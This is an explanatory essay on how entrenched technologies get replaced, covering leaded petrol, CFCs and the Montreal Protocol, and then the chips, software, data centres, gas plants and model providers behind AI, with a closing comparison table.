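Refiners began adding lead to petrol in the 1920s, and from the 1930s manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), a family of very stable gases, in refrigerators, air conditioners, foams and spray cans. Both spread around the world and harmed people who had never bought them. Governments have since phased out both almost completely. Each was one ingredient in a larger system, so governments could ban it and leave the cars, roads and refrigerators in place. Removing them was easier than moving the internet off IPv4, but ending the sale of leaded petrol for cars still took almost fifty years.

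### Why refiners chose lead

In a petrol engine, the flame should spread smoothly from the spark. At high pressure, some of the fuel explodes before the flame arrives, which drivers hear as knocking. Engines that compress their fuel harder get more work from each litre but knock more easily. In December 1921, Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors (GM), found that the compound tetraethyl lead prevented knock. About three grams of lead per gallon was enough and added roughly a cent to the price.

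Midgley knew of alternatives. That October he had driven to an engineers' meeting in a car running on a blend with 30% alcohol. Alcohol and benzene both prevented knock, but refiners had to add about 10% or more of either. At 10%, American cars in 1925 would have needed nearly a billion gallons of alcohol a year, far more than the country's distilleries made for industry. GM could also patent the use of lead, whereas anyone could make alcohol. The historian William Kovarik argues that this turned the company against alcohol. The patents surely helped lead's case, though lead would have had a strong advantage without them because refiners needed so little of it.

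Doctors already knew that lead was poisonous. In October 1924 five workers died after making the additive at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey, and New York City and several other places banned leaded petrol. At a conference the US Surgeon General called in May 1925, the physiologist Yandell Henderson warned that poisoning from exhaust would spread so gradually that nearly everyone would be using the fuel before the public noticed. A government committee then examined 252 drivers and garage workers over about seven months. It found no good grounds for a ban, but asked the government to keep studying the question as use grew.

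The government did not follow this up. For about forty years most of the research came from Robert Kehoe, whose laboratory depended on money from the companies that made and sold the additive. The Collingridge dilemma fits this case only partly, because although nobody could measure the harm in 1925, critics had described it accurately and proposed a way to find out more. By the late 1930s most American petrol contained lead, and carmakers were designing engines around the higher compression it allowed.

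### Catalytic converters and lead credits

Use of leaded petrol began to decline because lead damaged catalytic converters. The US Clean Air Act of 1970 required carmakers to cut carbon monoxide and unburned fuel in exhaust by 90%. They chose the catalytic converter, in which metals such as platinum turn these pollutants into carbon dioxide and water. Lead coats the metal and stops it working, so GM, which had helped to create the lead additive, now needed unleaded petrol.

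From July 1974 the EPA required larger filling stations to sell unleaded petrol. New cars had filler necks too narrow for the nozzle of a leaded pump. Leaded sales fell as older cars wore out. But leaded petrol was a few cents cheaper, and EPA surveys in the early 1980s found that more than one in ten drivers whose cars needed unleaded were filling them with leaded.

The EPA also limited lead on health grounds. The additive's makers sued, and in 1976 a federal appeals court ruled for the agency by five votes to four, accepting that it could act on a significant risk without waiting for proof of harm. The limit fell to 1.1 grams per gallon of leaded petrol in November 1982, 0.5 in July 1985 and 0.1 in January 1986. To ease the change, the EPA let refiners that used less lead than their limit allowed sell the difference to other refiners.

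Suppose two refineries each make 100 million gallons of leaded petrol, and the limit falls from 1.1 grams of lead per gallon to 0.5. Each must remove 60 million grams. One can do this for 1 cent a gram and the other for 3 cents, so acting separately they spend $0.6 million and $1.8 million. If the first cuts to 0.1 grams per gallon instead, it can sell credits for 40 million grams, and the second needs to remove only 20 million. Together they spend $1.6 million instead of $2.4 million, and the petrol contains the same total amount of lead. If credits sell for 2 cents a gram, each refinery is $0.4 million better off.

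From 1985 refiners could also save credits for later use, which rewarded early cuts in lead. The EPA expected this alone to save refiners about $226 million. Suzi Kerr and Richard Newell later found that tighter limits led refineries to invest sooner in equipment for making high-octane petrol, which resists knock without lead. The trading system ended once nearly all the lead was gone.

The health evidence came partly from a national survey that happened to be under way. Between 1976 and 1980, the lead used in American petrol fell by about half. Joseph Annest and colleagues reported in 1983 that average blood lead fell by 37% over the same period, from 14.6 to 9.2 micrograms per decilitre. Blood lead also rose and fell with seasonal petrol sales, which is hard to explain by old paint or water pipes. By around 1990 the average was 2.8 micrograms per decilitre. Food companies had also stopped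 sealing cans with lead solder, so petrol does not account for all of the later decline.

In 1985 the EPA estimated that the final cut in the lead content of petrol would cost refiners about $600 million in 1986 and bring benefits of $7.8 billion. Most of the estimated benefit came from lower blood pressure in adults, the newest and least certain part of the estimate. Without the blood pressure benefit, the total was about $1.9 billion, including lower medical and schooling costs for children and less corrosion in engines. The cost to refiners was about half a cent a gallon, spread over the roughly 100 billion gallons Americans bought that year.

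### The last countries and the last aircraft

Unleaded petrol was close to a drop-in substitute. Cars with catalytic converters needed it, and most older cars could burn it. Some old engines relied on lead to protect their valve seats, but their owners could use another additive or fit harder seats. Even so, the United States did not completely ban leaded petrol for road vehicles until 1996, and more than 100 countries still sold it in 2002, when the UN Environment Programme began a campaign against it.

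Small refineries needed money for new equipment, and makers of the lead additive had a reason to protect their remaining market. One of them, the British-based Innospec, pleaded guilty in 2010 to bribing officials in Indonesia and Iraq to keep buying it. Algeria's filling stations sold the last leaded petrol for cars in July 2021. UNEP credits the worldwide removal with preventing more than 1.2 million early deaths a year and saving about $2.4 trillion, but these estimates are very rough, extrapolated from a few countries' health data.

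Some replacements for lead also caused harm. Refiners raised octane partly with more benzene and similar compounds, and benzene causes leukaemia, so regulators later limited it too. American refiners also used a chemical called MTBE, which leaked from underground tanks and made drinking water taste and smell unpleasant at very low concentrations. California and other states banned it in the early 2000s, and refiners turned to ethanol, the alcohol Midgley had tried in 1921.

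Small piston-engined aircraft still burn leaded petrol. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA, 2026) published a plan on 30 July 2026 to end this, after a 2024 law set 2030 as the goal. In Alaska, where distributing fuel is harder, leaded fuel may continue until the end of 2032. AVweb's *Final Unleaded Avgas Transition Plan Is Here* describes tests of three competing unleaded fuels. Each maker supports mixing its fuel with leaded fuel, but none supports mixing it with a rival's. The country could therefore split into regional fuel markets, much as its railways once split into regions with different track gauges.

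None of the three fuels can simply replace leaded fuel. AVweb reports that every aircraft will need at least a new fuel placard, revised operating information and a logbook entry, usually made by a certified mechanic, and that some will need new parts. Airports that take federal grants must also keep selling leaded fuel until replacements are widely available, so that pilots are not stranded without a suitable fuel. The FAA expects to finish its first round of tests in spring 2027 and to set a detailed national schedule late that year. *FAA Plans Updated Unleaded Avgas Roadmap* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the agency's deputy administrator called the timetable aggressive. Refiners also have little reason to hurry, because the market is well under 1% of American petrol sales.

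### How a safe refrigerant damaged the ozone layer

Midgley also led the team that developed CFCs as refrigerants in 1928. Home refrigerators at the time used gases such as ammonia, sulphur dioxide and methyl chloride, and leaks sometimes killed people. CFCs do not burn and are barely toxic, so they made kitchens much safer.

Their stability caused a different problem high in the atmosphere. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs were destroying ozone, which absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. The process runs as follows:

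1. A CFC molecule survives for decades and drifts up to the stratosphere.
2. Strong ultraviolet light there breaks it apart and frees a chlorine atom.
3. The chlorine takes an oxygen atom from ozone: Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂.
4. The new molecule meets a loose oxygen atom and releases the chlorine: ClO + O → Cl + O₂.

The chlorine can then react again, and one atom can destroy tens of thousands of ozone molecules. The United States and a few other countries banned most CFC spray cans in the late 1970s, but CFC use in refrigeration, foams and cleaning kept growing.

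In 1985 British scientists reported that spring ozone over the Halley research station in Antarctica had fallen by more than a third. Nobody had predicted this "ozone hole". NOAA (2026), the US atmospheric research agency, explains that a ring of wind around Antarctica traps very cold air, in which clouds form and greatly speed up the reactions that destroy ozone. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, while researchers were still flying through the hole to collect the measurements that established its cause.

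### How the Montreal Protocol works

The Protocol limits production and trade and does not require anyone to scrap a working refrigerator. Its main parts are:

1. Each country limits its production and its consumption, which means production plus imports minus exports. Amounts count in proportion to how much ozone each chemical destroys, so industry can choose which uses to cut first.
2. The 1987 schedule froze the main CFCs at their 1986 level and then required cuts of 20% and 50% by the late 1990s. Poorer countries had ten more years.
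3. Members stop trading CFCs, and some products that contain them, with countries that have not joined.
4. Since 1991 a fund, paid for by richer countries, has covered the extra cost of switching in poorer ones. It had approved around $4 billion by the early 2020s, and rich and poor countries have equal numbers of seats on its board.
5. Panels of scientists and engineers, including engineers from industry, report regularly on the ozone layer and on which uses have workable alternatives.
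6. Members can tighten the schedule for a listed chemical by a vote that binds everyone. Adding a new group of chemicals needs an amendment, which each country must ratify.

The trade limits worked like a network effect. A country that stayed out lost little when there were few members, but each new member removed another supplier and another customer from the market open to non-members. The fund removed a different obstacle, which was that China and India had little reason to pay to fix a problem that richer countries had mostly caused.

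The Montreal Protocol's first schedule, a 50% cut in CFCs, was too weak to stop them building up in the air. Suppose the air holds ten years' worth of emissions of a gas that lasts 50 years on average. About one-fiftieth of the gas breaks down each year, which equals 20% of a year's emissions. Emissions must then fall by 80% to stop the total rising, and a 50% cut only slows the rise. Members agreed in 1990 to end CFC production by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date for richer countries to 1996. Poorer countries followed in 2010. The later rules could be much stricter because the treaty let members revise the early ones quickly.

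World CFC production exceeded a million tonnes a year in the late 1980s. The 2022 scientific assessment found that countries had phased out nearly 99% of the banned substances, according to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026).

### Whether industry already had replacements

A common account is that industry accepted the Protocol only because it already had substitutes to sell. The usual example is DuPont, an American company that made about a quarter of the world's CFCs. It endorsed international limits in 1986, a year before the treaty, and stood to gain if regulation replaced a cheap product with an expensive one that few rivals could make.

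The dates support only part of this. DuPont had studied substitutes in the 1970s but cut the work back around 1980, when new regulation looked unlikely. In 1986 it said it could have alternatives ready in about five years if the market would pay for them. The most important one for refrigerators and car air conditioners was HFC-134a, a hydrofluorocarbon (HFC), which contains no chlorine. CFC producers set up a joint programme to test its toxicity only after the Protocol, and large-scale production began around 1990. DuPont did not promise to stop making CFCs until March 1988, days after an international panel reported that ozone was falling outside Antarctica as well.

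European producers had the same chemistry available but were more reluctant, and their governments pressed for weaker cuts in 1987. The political scientist Edward Parson concluded in *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003) that most progress on alternatives came after the rules. That seems right, because although companies had promising candidates, which made limits easier to accept, the expectation of limits gave them a reason to turn them into products.

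Most CFC users adopted a range of alternatives rather than wait for a single replacement chemical. Electronics firms found they could clean circuit boards with water or avoid the need to clean them. The Protocol's technical panel later estimated that conservation, redesigned processes and non-fluorocarbon substances had replaced about 80% of the CFC use that would otherwise have occurred, while HFCs and related gases had replaced only about 20%. The extent of the changes needed to existing equipment varied widely.

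| Use | Replacement | What users had to change |
|---|---|---|
| Petrol for cars | Unleaded petrol | Usually nothing |
| Petrol for aircraft | Rival unleaded fuels | Paperwork for every aircraft, parts for some |
| CFCs in spray cans | Propane and butane, or pumps | Fire protection in factories |
| CFCs in refrigerators | HFC-134a, later isobutane | New machines, or new oil and often seals |
| CFCs for cleaning electronics | Water or no-clean methods | The production process |

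Drop-in substitutes therefore helped where they existed, but the Protocol did not depend on them. It let old machines run until they wore out, so owners needed a refrigerator with a new design only when they replaced the old one. Industry had valued the CFC-dependent equipment in the United States alone at about $135 billion. It also helped that few companies produced CFCs, because governments could control a small number of chemical plants instead of inspecting hundreds of millions of appliances.

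### What the ban left behind

The ban let old equipment keep running, so CFCs leaked for decades from refrigerators, air conditioners and building foam made before it. CFC-12, for example, lasts about 100 years in the air on average, so its concentration would fall by only about 40% in the first fifty years even if every leak stopped. Old machines also needed refilling, and in the 1990s smugglers brought large amounts of CFC-12 into the United States for old car air conditioners.

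Illicit production was discovered in 2018, when Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that the decline of CFC-11 in the air had slowed by about half. They calculated that emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year since 2012, although countries had reported almost no production since 2010. Campaigners then found foam factories in China using the gas because it was cheaper than legal alternatives. Researchers used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace roughly half of the increase, or somewhat more, to eastern China. Emissions dropped sharply by 2019 after Chinese authorities acted. Monitoring had detected the violation, but only after about five years, despite its scale.

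The Montreal Protocol exempts ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use as feedstocks, the raw materials for other chemicals, because negotiators assumed that only 0.5% would escape. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026), in *Continuing industrial emissions are delaying the recovery of the stratospheric ozone layer*, estimate that about 3.6% escapes. Negotiators had also expected feedstock use to decline, but it grew by 163% between 2000 and 2024. Together, the higher leak rate and the growth in use make emissions about 19 times what they would be with a 0.5% leak and constant use. According to the University of Bristol's *Industrial chemicals delay recovery of the ozone layer*, by mid-century the extra leaks could warm the climate as much as 300 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year.

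Reimann and colleagues estimate that the leaks could delay recovery outside the polar regions by seven years, with a range of six to eleven, to about 2073. The World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* gives earlier dates from the 2022 assessment, in which ozone should return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. The dates probably differ because 2073 refers to chlorine and bromine in the stratosphere, while the WMO dates refer to ozone itself. Ozone can recover sooner because rising carbon dioxide cools the stratosphere and slows ozone loss.

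Estimates of the chemical recovery date have slipped before. The University of Maryland's *High Emissions from Feedstocks and Aged Equipment are Delaying Ozone Recovery* reports a 17-year delay since the 2006 projections. The executive summary of a new assessment is out, and the full report is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

A single year's ozone hole is a poor guide to progress. The 2025 hole was the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, according to WMO (2026), but the 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. NOAA attributes the change to an unusually strong polar vortex, the ring of wind around Antarctica. It quotes an estimate that the hole would have been one to two million square miles larger if ozone-depleting chemicals had still been at their 2000 levels. The hole was wide but shallower than the worst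 ones. CIRES's *NOAA, NASA rank 2026 ozone hole among 10 largest on record* (2026) reports that ozone over the South Pole fell to 105 Dobson units, the standard measure, compared with a record low of 92 in 2006.

HFCs do not destroy ozone, but they add to climate change, and some trap thousands of times more heat than carbon dioxide (Wang, 2026, *世界气象组织：全球臭氧层恢复持续见效*). They were still an improvement on the CFCs they replaced. Over a century, a kilogram of CFC-12 warms the climate about seven or eight times as much as a kilogram of HFC-134a. But demand for cooling was growing fast, and an eightfold increase in use would have cancelled that gain.

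In 2016 the parties adopted the Kigali Amendment, which brought HFCs under the Protocol even though they do not damage ozone. Richer countries must cut them by 85% by 2036, and most poorer countries by 80% by 2045. At least 164 parties have ratified the amendment, which should avoid up to 0.5°C of warming by 2100, according to the WMO. Governments could reuse the existing fund, panels and reporting rules, which was much easier than negotiating a new treaty.

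Many new air conditioners use the next replacement, hydrofluoroolefins (HFOs), which break down within days or weeks and so barely warm the climate. But manufacturers make some HFOs from carbon tetrachloride, an ozone-depleting feedstock, and about 4.3% of it escapes, according to *Study finds leakage of CCl4 used as HFO feedstock could delay ozone*. The campaign group EIA reports that members of the Protocol discussed feedstocks for hours without reaching a decision.

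## The machines, power plants and software behind AI

The infrastructure behind AI is newer than the grids and gas networks described so far, and some of it wears out within a few years. It includes models (the trained programs that produce an AI system's answers), the chips that run them, and the tools for programming those chips. It also includes the buildings that house the chips, and the grid connections and power stations that supply their electricity.

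| Layer | How long it lasts | What makes it hard to change |
|---|---|---|
| Leading models | About seven weeks in the lead, a year or more in use | Software and procedures built around them |
| Chips | Five or six years in company accounts | Purchase price, matching software |
| Programming tools | Nvidia's CUDA dates from 2007 | Existing code and skills |
| Buildings | 25 to 40 years in company accounts | Location, power and cooling equipment |
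| Grid connections | 40 years or more | Long waits for a new one |
| Gas power stations | About 40 years | Construction cost, long contracts |

Companies and investors disagree about the useful life of chips. In January 2025 Amazon shortened the assumed life of some of its servers from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development, while Meta lengthened its own to five and a half. The investor Michael Burry argued later that year that the big technology companies were overstating how long their chips would stay useful. A Google executive replied, in effect, that the company's seven- and eight-year-old AI chips were still fully in use.

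New chip models take over sales quickly. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, began selling its H100 in 2022. By January 2026 the H100 brought in less than 10% of the company's AI revenue, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). But the H100s already in data centres can keep working. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry, lists the chip's price as about $25,000 and its power draw as 700 watts. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, a year's electricity costs about $490, or 2% of the purchase price, and cooling and the rest of the server might double that. The owner gains from keeping an old chip running as long as customers will pay more than its running cost.

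A shortage of power changes that calculation. The computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for power capacity doubles every ten months. These rates imply that computing per watt doubles about every 23 months. An owner who cannot get a bigger grid connection could therefore get roughly four times as much computing from the existing connection and building by replacing four-year-old chips.

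### The hardware lottery

Hooker (2020) argued in *The Hardware Lottery* that a research idea can win because it suits the available chips and software, even if other ideas are better. Her main example is the neural network, a program that learns from examples by adjusting many numerical weights. Researchers had most of the necessary methods by the end of the 1980s, but the field did not widely accept deep networks, which have many layers, until the 2010s.

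Hooker attributes much of the delay to hardware. Most of the computation in a neural network consists of multiplying matrices, which are large tables of numbers. Ordinary processors handled this badly because data had to pass between processor and memory through a single narrow channel. Graphics processing units (GPUs), which companies had developed for video games and animation, do many simple calculations at once. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later another team did the same with two ordinary cores and four GPUs.

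Programming languages had a similar effect. Until the mid-1990s AI students learned LISP and Prolog, which suited programs built from logical rules and made neural networks cumbersome to write. Several specialised computers of the 1980s also favoured logic programs.

Neural networks are strong evidence for Hooker's argument, because much the same idea did poorly on one kind of machine and well on another. Her newer example, capsule networks, is weaker. This design for recognising images runs reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on GPUs and other AI chips. Nobody knows whether it would have beaten the standard designs on better-suited hardware, and Hooker concedes that such counterfactuals are hard to test. Cowan faced the same difficulty with reactors that nobody had developed.

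The economics of chips favour established ideas. In 2020, Hooker estimated that a new chip cost $30 million to $80 million and took two to three years to develop, and a design pays off only if it is used for more than three years. Manufacturers therefore build for models that already have customers. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) replies that researchers can influence hardware too, by writing algorithms for chips that are not yet widely available, which gives manufacturers a reason to make them. This seems most practical for researchers whose employers buy a lot of chips.

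### The transformer and its challengers

Nearly all leading language models use the transformer, a neural network design that Google researchers published in 2017. Earlier language models mostly processed one word at a time, and each step depended on the one before. A transformer in training compares all the words in a passage at once, which keeps a GPU fully occupied. The number of comparisons grows with the square of the passage's length, so a passage ten times as long needs a hundred times as many. Developers accepted this because GPUs do such calculations efficiently.

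Nvidia then designed its chips around the transformer, and the H100 has circuits that speed it up. *The AI Regime* (Moggi, 2026) describes AI as a path-dependent system in which hardware and software improvements reinforce each other and companies seek progress mainly by using more data and computing power. This resembles Unruh's account of power plants and the institutions that grew up with them.

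Some developers of alternatives to the transformer have adapted their designs to existing chips instead of waiting for new ones. Mamba, which Albert Gu and Tri Dao introduced in 2023, compresses the text it has processed into a fixed-size memory, so its computation grows only in proportion to the length of the text. In 2024 they reworked the design so that most of its calculations became matrix multiplications, and its central component ran two to eight times faster on the same kind of chip. Nvidia, Alibaba and others have since released models that combine layers of this general type with a smaller number of transformer layers.

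A new AI method has a much better chance of succeeding if it can reuse the calculations that current chips do quickly. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that hardware built for transformers could hold back text diffusion, in which a model drafts a whole passage and refines it in several rounds. But the same year, the start-up Inception reported a diffusion model that produced over 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) a second on ordinary H100 chips. Its network was a transformer, so existing chips suited it well.

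### CUDA and rival chips

CUDA is Nvidia's system for programming its GPUs. Most AI researchers use it indirectly, through a toolkit such as PyTorch, which calls on libraries that Nvidia has spent years tuning. Those libraries run only on Nvidia's chips. Each new user adds code, bug reports and programming experience, so CUDA has a network effect much like the one David described for typists.

The cost of switching is largely fixed, so it is a small obstacle for the biggest customers. Suppose moving to a rival chip requires $20 million of programming and testing, and the rival is 20% cheaper. A company that spends $100 million on chips breaks even, while one that spends $10 billion saves nearly $2 billion.

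The biggest customers have begun to switch. Google designed its tensor processing units (TPUs) for its own use, but SemiAnalysis reports that the company now sells them to others, including Meta and the AI developer Anthropic, which wanted at least a million. City AM's *Broadcom tightens grip on AI infrastructure with Anthropic, Google deal* describes a further agreement for about 3.5 gigawatts of TPU capacity from 2027. Broadcom, which helps Google develop the chips, shipped roughly 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026. Epoch AI's *AI chips* rates these as equal to two million H100s, twice the previous quarter's total.

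Nvidia still accounted for more than 60% of the world's AI computing capacity in early 2026. Broadcom's chief executive claims that the newest TPU matches or beats Nvidia's latest GPU, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*, but he has a commercial interest in saying so. Epoch AI cautions that its conversions into H100 equivalents are approximate, since chips also differ in memory and software stability.

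Gateway technologies are also making it easier to leave CUDA. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Google was working with Meta to make PyTorch run well on TPUs, which would let customers keep most of their existing code. In China, American export controls have given Huawei a protected market for its chips, somewhat as Ontario's utility did for the Candu reactor. Huawei is still far behind. Epoch AI estimates that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest data centre, in Tennessee.

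The rival chips weaken Nvidia's position more than the transformer's. TPUs also specialise in matrix multiplication, and Hooker noted that capsule networks ran badly on them too. Users could have five chip makers to choose from and still have no good hardware for an unusual model design.

### Gas plants for data centres

Power and buildings now account for a large part of AI's costs. Epoch AI estimates that the data centre Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has about 1.1 gigawatts of power capacity and cost about $35 billion. CRN reports that Broadcom and two investment firms plan to finance more than 20 gigawatts of capacity for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2028, starting with $35 billion for one gigawatt. At those prices, 20 gigawatts would cost between $640 billion and $700 billion. All the world's AI chips needed just over 10 gigawatts in January 2026.

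Grids cannot connect sites of this size quickly. In 2024 the utility that serves northern Virginia, the world's largest cluster of data centres, warned that big new ones might wait up to seven years. Many developers have turned to gas instead, either from plants on the site or from ones a utility builds for them. These projects date from 2025:

| Site | Gas capacity | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Homer City, Pennsylvania | About 4,400 MW | New plant where a coal plant closed in 2023 |
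| Richland Parish, Louisiana (Meta) | 2,262 MW | Three plants owned by the utility Entergy |
| Abilene, Texas (OpenAI) | About 360 MW | Turbines on the site |
| Memphis, Tennessee (xAI) | 247 MW | Permit for 15 turbines on the site |

Global Energy Monitor counted about 250 gigawatts of gas capacity in development in the United States in January 2026, with more than a third of it meant to supply data centres directly. According to the estimate cited earlier, 12 gigawatts of new gas plants commits the world to about 1 gigatonne of carbon dioxide. At that rate, the capacity meant for data centres would commit it to about 7 gigatonnes. Developers will not build all of the planned capacity. Turbines are scarce, and GE Vernova, a major manufacturer, had orders and reservations for about 80 gigawatts at the end of 2025, from customers of all kinds.

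The plants may outlast the demand that justified them. Meta's contract with Entergy runs for 15 years, while a large gas plant can run for about 40. If the three Louisiana plants ran at 60% of capacity and emitted 0.4 tonnes per megawatt-hour, they would emit about 190 million tonnes over 40 years, 119 million of them after the contract ended. Entergy could by then sell the power to other customers, who would also take on any remaining cost, so the plants might keep running even if demand for AI collapsed.

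Some of the equipment is easier to remove. xAI first powered its Memphis site with rented turbines on trailers, which their owner can move to another customer once the site has a grid connection. Long contracts can also support cleaner power. In 2024, Microsoft agreed to buy 20 years of output from a restarted reactor at Three Mile Island.

### Whether AI locks in environmental harm

In *Our New Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure*, Robbins and van Wynsberghe (2022) argue that AI, which already uses infrastructure, is becoming infrastructure itself. Like a power grid, it is built into other services, and people notice it mainly when it fails. They cite a 2021 Facebook outage that left many businesses in Ghana unable to function. They argue that once governments, banks and hospitals depend on AI, society will be committed to everything AI needs, including mines, chip factories, sensors,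 data networks and the disposal of old machines. Models also need retraining when the world changes, as many did when behaviour shifted during the COVID-19 pandemic.

Their evidence is weaker than their conclusion. They say that nobody knows AI's full environmental impact, and argue that this is a reason to measure it before becoming dependent on AI. They also treat AI's layers as one system, though a training run stops emitting when it ends and a gas plant can keep emitting for decades. One figure they repeat, 626,000 pounds of carbon dioxide for a large model, comes from a 2019 estimate of an unusually wasteful search through many model designs. Google researchers later calculated that the estimate for that search was 88 times too high.

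Schön, Hoffmann and Becker (2025), in *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, also list path dependence among AI's risks. They report that Google's emissions were 51% higher in 2024 than in 2019, despite more efficient equipment and more purchases of renewable power. This is good evidence that efficiency has not kept up with growth, but it does not by itself show lock-in. A data centre can run on any source of electricity, so a cleaner grid would cut its emissions without changing the chips or models. The case for lock-in is strongest for power plants built to serve a single site or under long contracts.

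### What growth does to turnover

Growth speeds up turnover, much more at AI's pace than at the 3% a year in the earlier example. If the stock multiplies by g each year and nothing retires, equipment added over t years makes up 1 − 1/gᵗ of the final total. For a stock that doubles yearly, two years of additions make up 1 − 1/4, or 75%.

Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025. Its figures from November 2026 show the stock growing 2.6 times over a year, which means it doubles about every nine months. At that rate, computing power added in the previous two years makes up 85% of the stock.

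| Growth in stock per year | Share added in 1 year | In 2 years | In 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 67% | 89% | 96% |
| 2.6 times | 62% | 85% | 94% |
| 2 times | 50% | 75% | 88% |
| 1.5 times | 33% | 56% | 70% |
| None, chips last 6 years | 17% | 33% | 50% |

A new requirement for chips, such as a built-in safety feature, could therefore spread through most of the world's AI computing within two years of the first compliant chip. But designing that chip might take another two years, and old designs would keep selling in the meantime. With AI computing growing 2.6-fold a year, the stock without the feature would grow almost sevenfold before the first compliant chip arrived. Two years later, that stock would be only 15% of the total, but still nearly seven times all the AI computing that existed when the rule was announced. That might be tolerable for a rule meant to save energy, but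 not for one meant to stop anyone from training a dangerous model.

These shares measure computing power. Shares measured by number of chips change more slowly because new chips are more powerful. For example, Broadcom's shipments of TPUs rose by about 65% between the second and third quarters of 2026, while the computing power of those shipments doubled.

The opportunity would close abruptly if growth stopped. Suppose the stock of chips has been growing 2.6-fold a year, each chip lasts six years, and once growth stops, owners only replace chips that wear out. Only about 5% of the stock would be more than three years old and so due for replacement in the next three years, compared with 50% if ages were evenly spread. About 62% would be less than a year old and would not be replaced until the sixth year. Growth has already slowed. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of chips sold each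 quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. It also sees some signs of a further slowdown, though they are not statistically significant.

### Changing models and changing providers

Leading AI models replace one another much faster than chips do. OpenAI's GPT-4 held first place on Epoch AI's index of model capabilities for about a year, until February 2024. The lead then changed 17 times through June 2026, and the median time in first place was about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. By November 2026, two newer models, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, headed the index, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

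This is hard to reconcile with Arthur's model of lock-in. Close substitutes are also available, since Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. DeLong, in *Paul Kedrosky Presents Us with the ECI*, argues that if the top model's advantage over the rest has shrunk from 26% to 6%, the market is no longer winner-take-all. But the turnover is mostly among transformers from a few large developers. It shows that no single model is locked in, but it is little evidence of whether the transformer design or the machines the models run on are locked in.

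Businesses do not necessarily switch to whichever AI provider is leading. In a 2025 survey by Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, only 11% of firms had switched providers in the past year, while 66% had moved to a newer model from their existing provider. Yet Menlo also estimated that OpenAI's share of business use had fallen from 50% to 25% in under two years. Firms may be keeping existing projects with the same provider and choosing a different one for new projects, which would explain both findings. Many firms also use several models at once. In another 2025 survey, by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, 37% of the technology executives questioned used five or more models, up from 29% a year earlier.

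Some of those executives said that agents, AI systems that carry out tasks in many steps, were making it harder to switch. A firm writes instructions for an agent, connects it to internal software, decides what it may do and tests the result, all with a particular model in mind. Small differences between models add up over many steps. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a 20-step task without error 82% of the time. If a new model given the same instructions gets each step right 97% of the time, that rate falls to 54%, even if the new model would do better than the old one after careful adjustment.

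*When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (Schieferdecker, 2026) describes how this dependence can deepen in software development. Specifications, tests, activity logs and company guidelines used to be documents for human engineers and are becoming inputs that steer AI agents. Schieferdecker expects control over these inputs to become strategically important. Her argument is mostly conceptual, and she does not measure the cost of switching providers. Agents could make switching cheaper, since they can rewrite and test the code that ties a firm to one provider.

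Common standards also make it easier to switch models. In 2024, Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect models to data and tools, and OpenAI and Google adopted it the next year. A firm can then change the model without rebuilding each connection, though it still has to retest the agent.

Providers can also force a switch. In June 2025 Anthropic gave Windsurf, a maker of programming software, less than five days' notice before cutting off most of its direct access to Anthropic's models. Windsurf stayed in business by promoting a rival model from Google and letting customers connect their own Anthropic accounts. It could do this because its product already worked with several models.

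Firms can still fall back on their own staff in many cases. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models on real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it sets for employees. A firm that no longer trains people to do the work would find it much harder to leave its provider, even if the software were easy to replace.

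## Why some systems were redirected and others were not

In this table, years run from the first firm decision or major policy to completion.

| System | Life of equipment | Who had to act | Drop-in substitute | Who paid | Years taken | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light-water reactors, United States | Several decades | Utilities, reactor makers, a regulator | No | Government and investors | About 11 expected for one plant | Two alternatives have permits, neither is running |
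| Car-dependent towns, United States | A century or more | Millions of owners, local governments | No | No general programme | No date set | Little change |
| Petrol and diesel cars, Norway | 15 to 20 years | Every car buyer | Nearly, with chargers | Taxpayers, buyers of petrol cars | 36 so far | 98% of new cars, over a third of the fleet |
| Coal power, Britain | About 40 years | A few power companies | Yes, existing gas plants | Owners, electricity customers | 9 | Complete |
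| Town gas, Britain | Appliances 15 years or more, mains longer | One public industry | No | The industry | 11 | Complete |
| Gas heating, Britain | Boilers about 15 years | Every household | No | Households, with grants | No date set | Few homes changed |
| ARPANET's first protocol | No fixed life (software) | One agency, a few hundred hosts | No | Each site | 3 | Complete |
| IPv4 | No fixed life (software) | Tens of thousands of networks | No | Each network | 31 so far | About half of users have IPv6 |
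| Leaded petrol for cars | Cars 15 to 20 years | Refiners, over 100 governments | Nearly | Refiners and drivers | 22 in the United States, 47 worldwide | Complete |
| CFCs | Refrigerators 10 to 20 years | A few producers, nearly every government | For some uses | Users, plus a fund for poorer countries | 9 in richer countries, 23 worldwide | Production almost ended |
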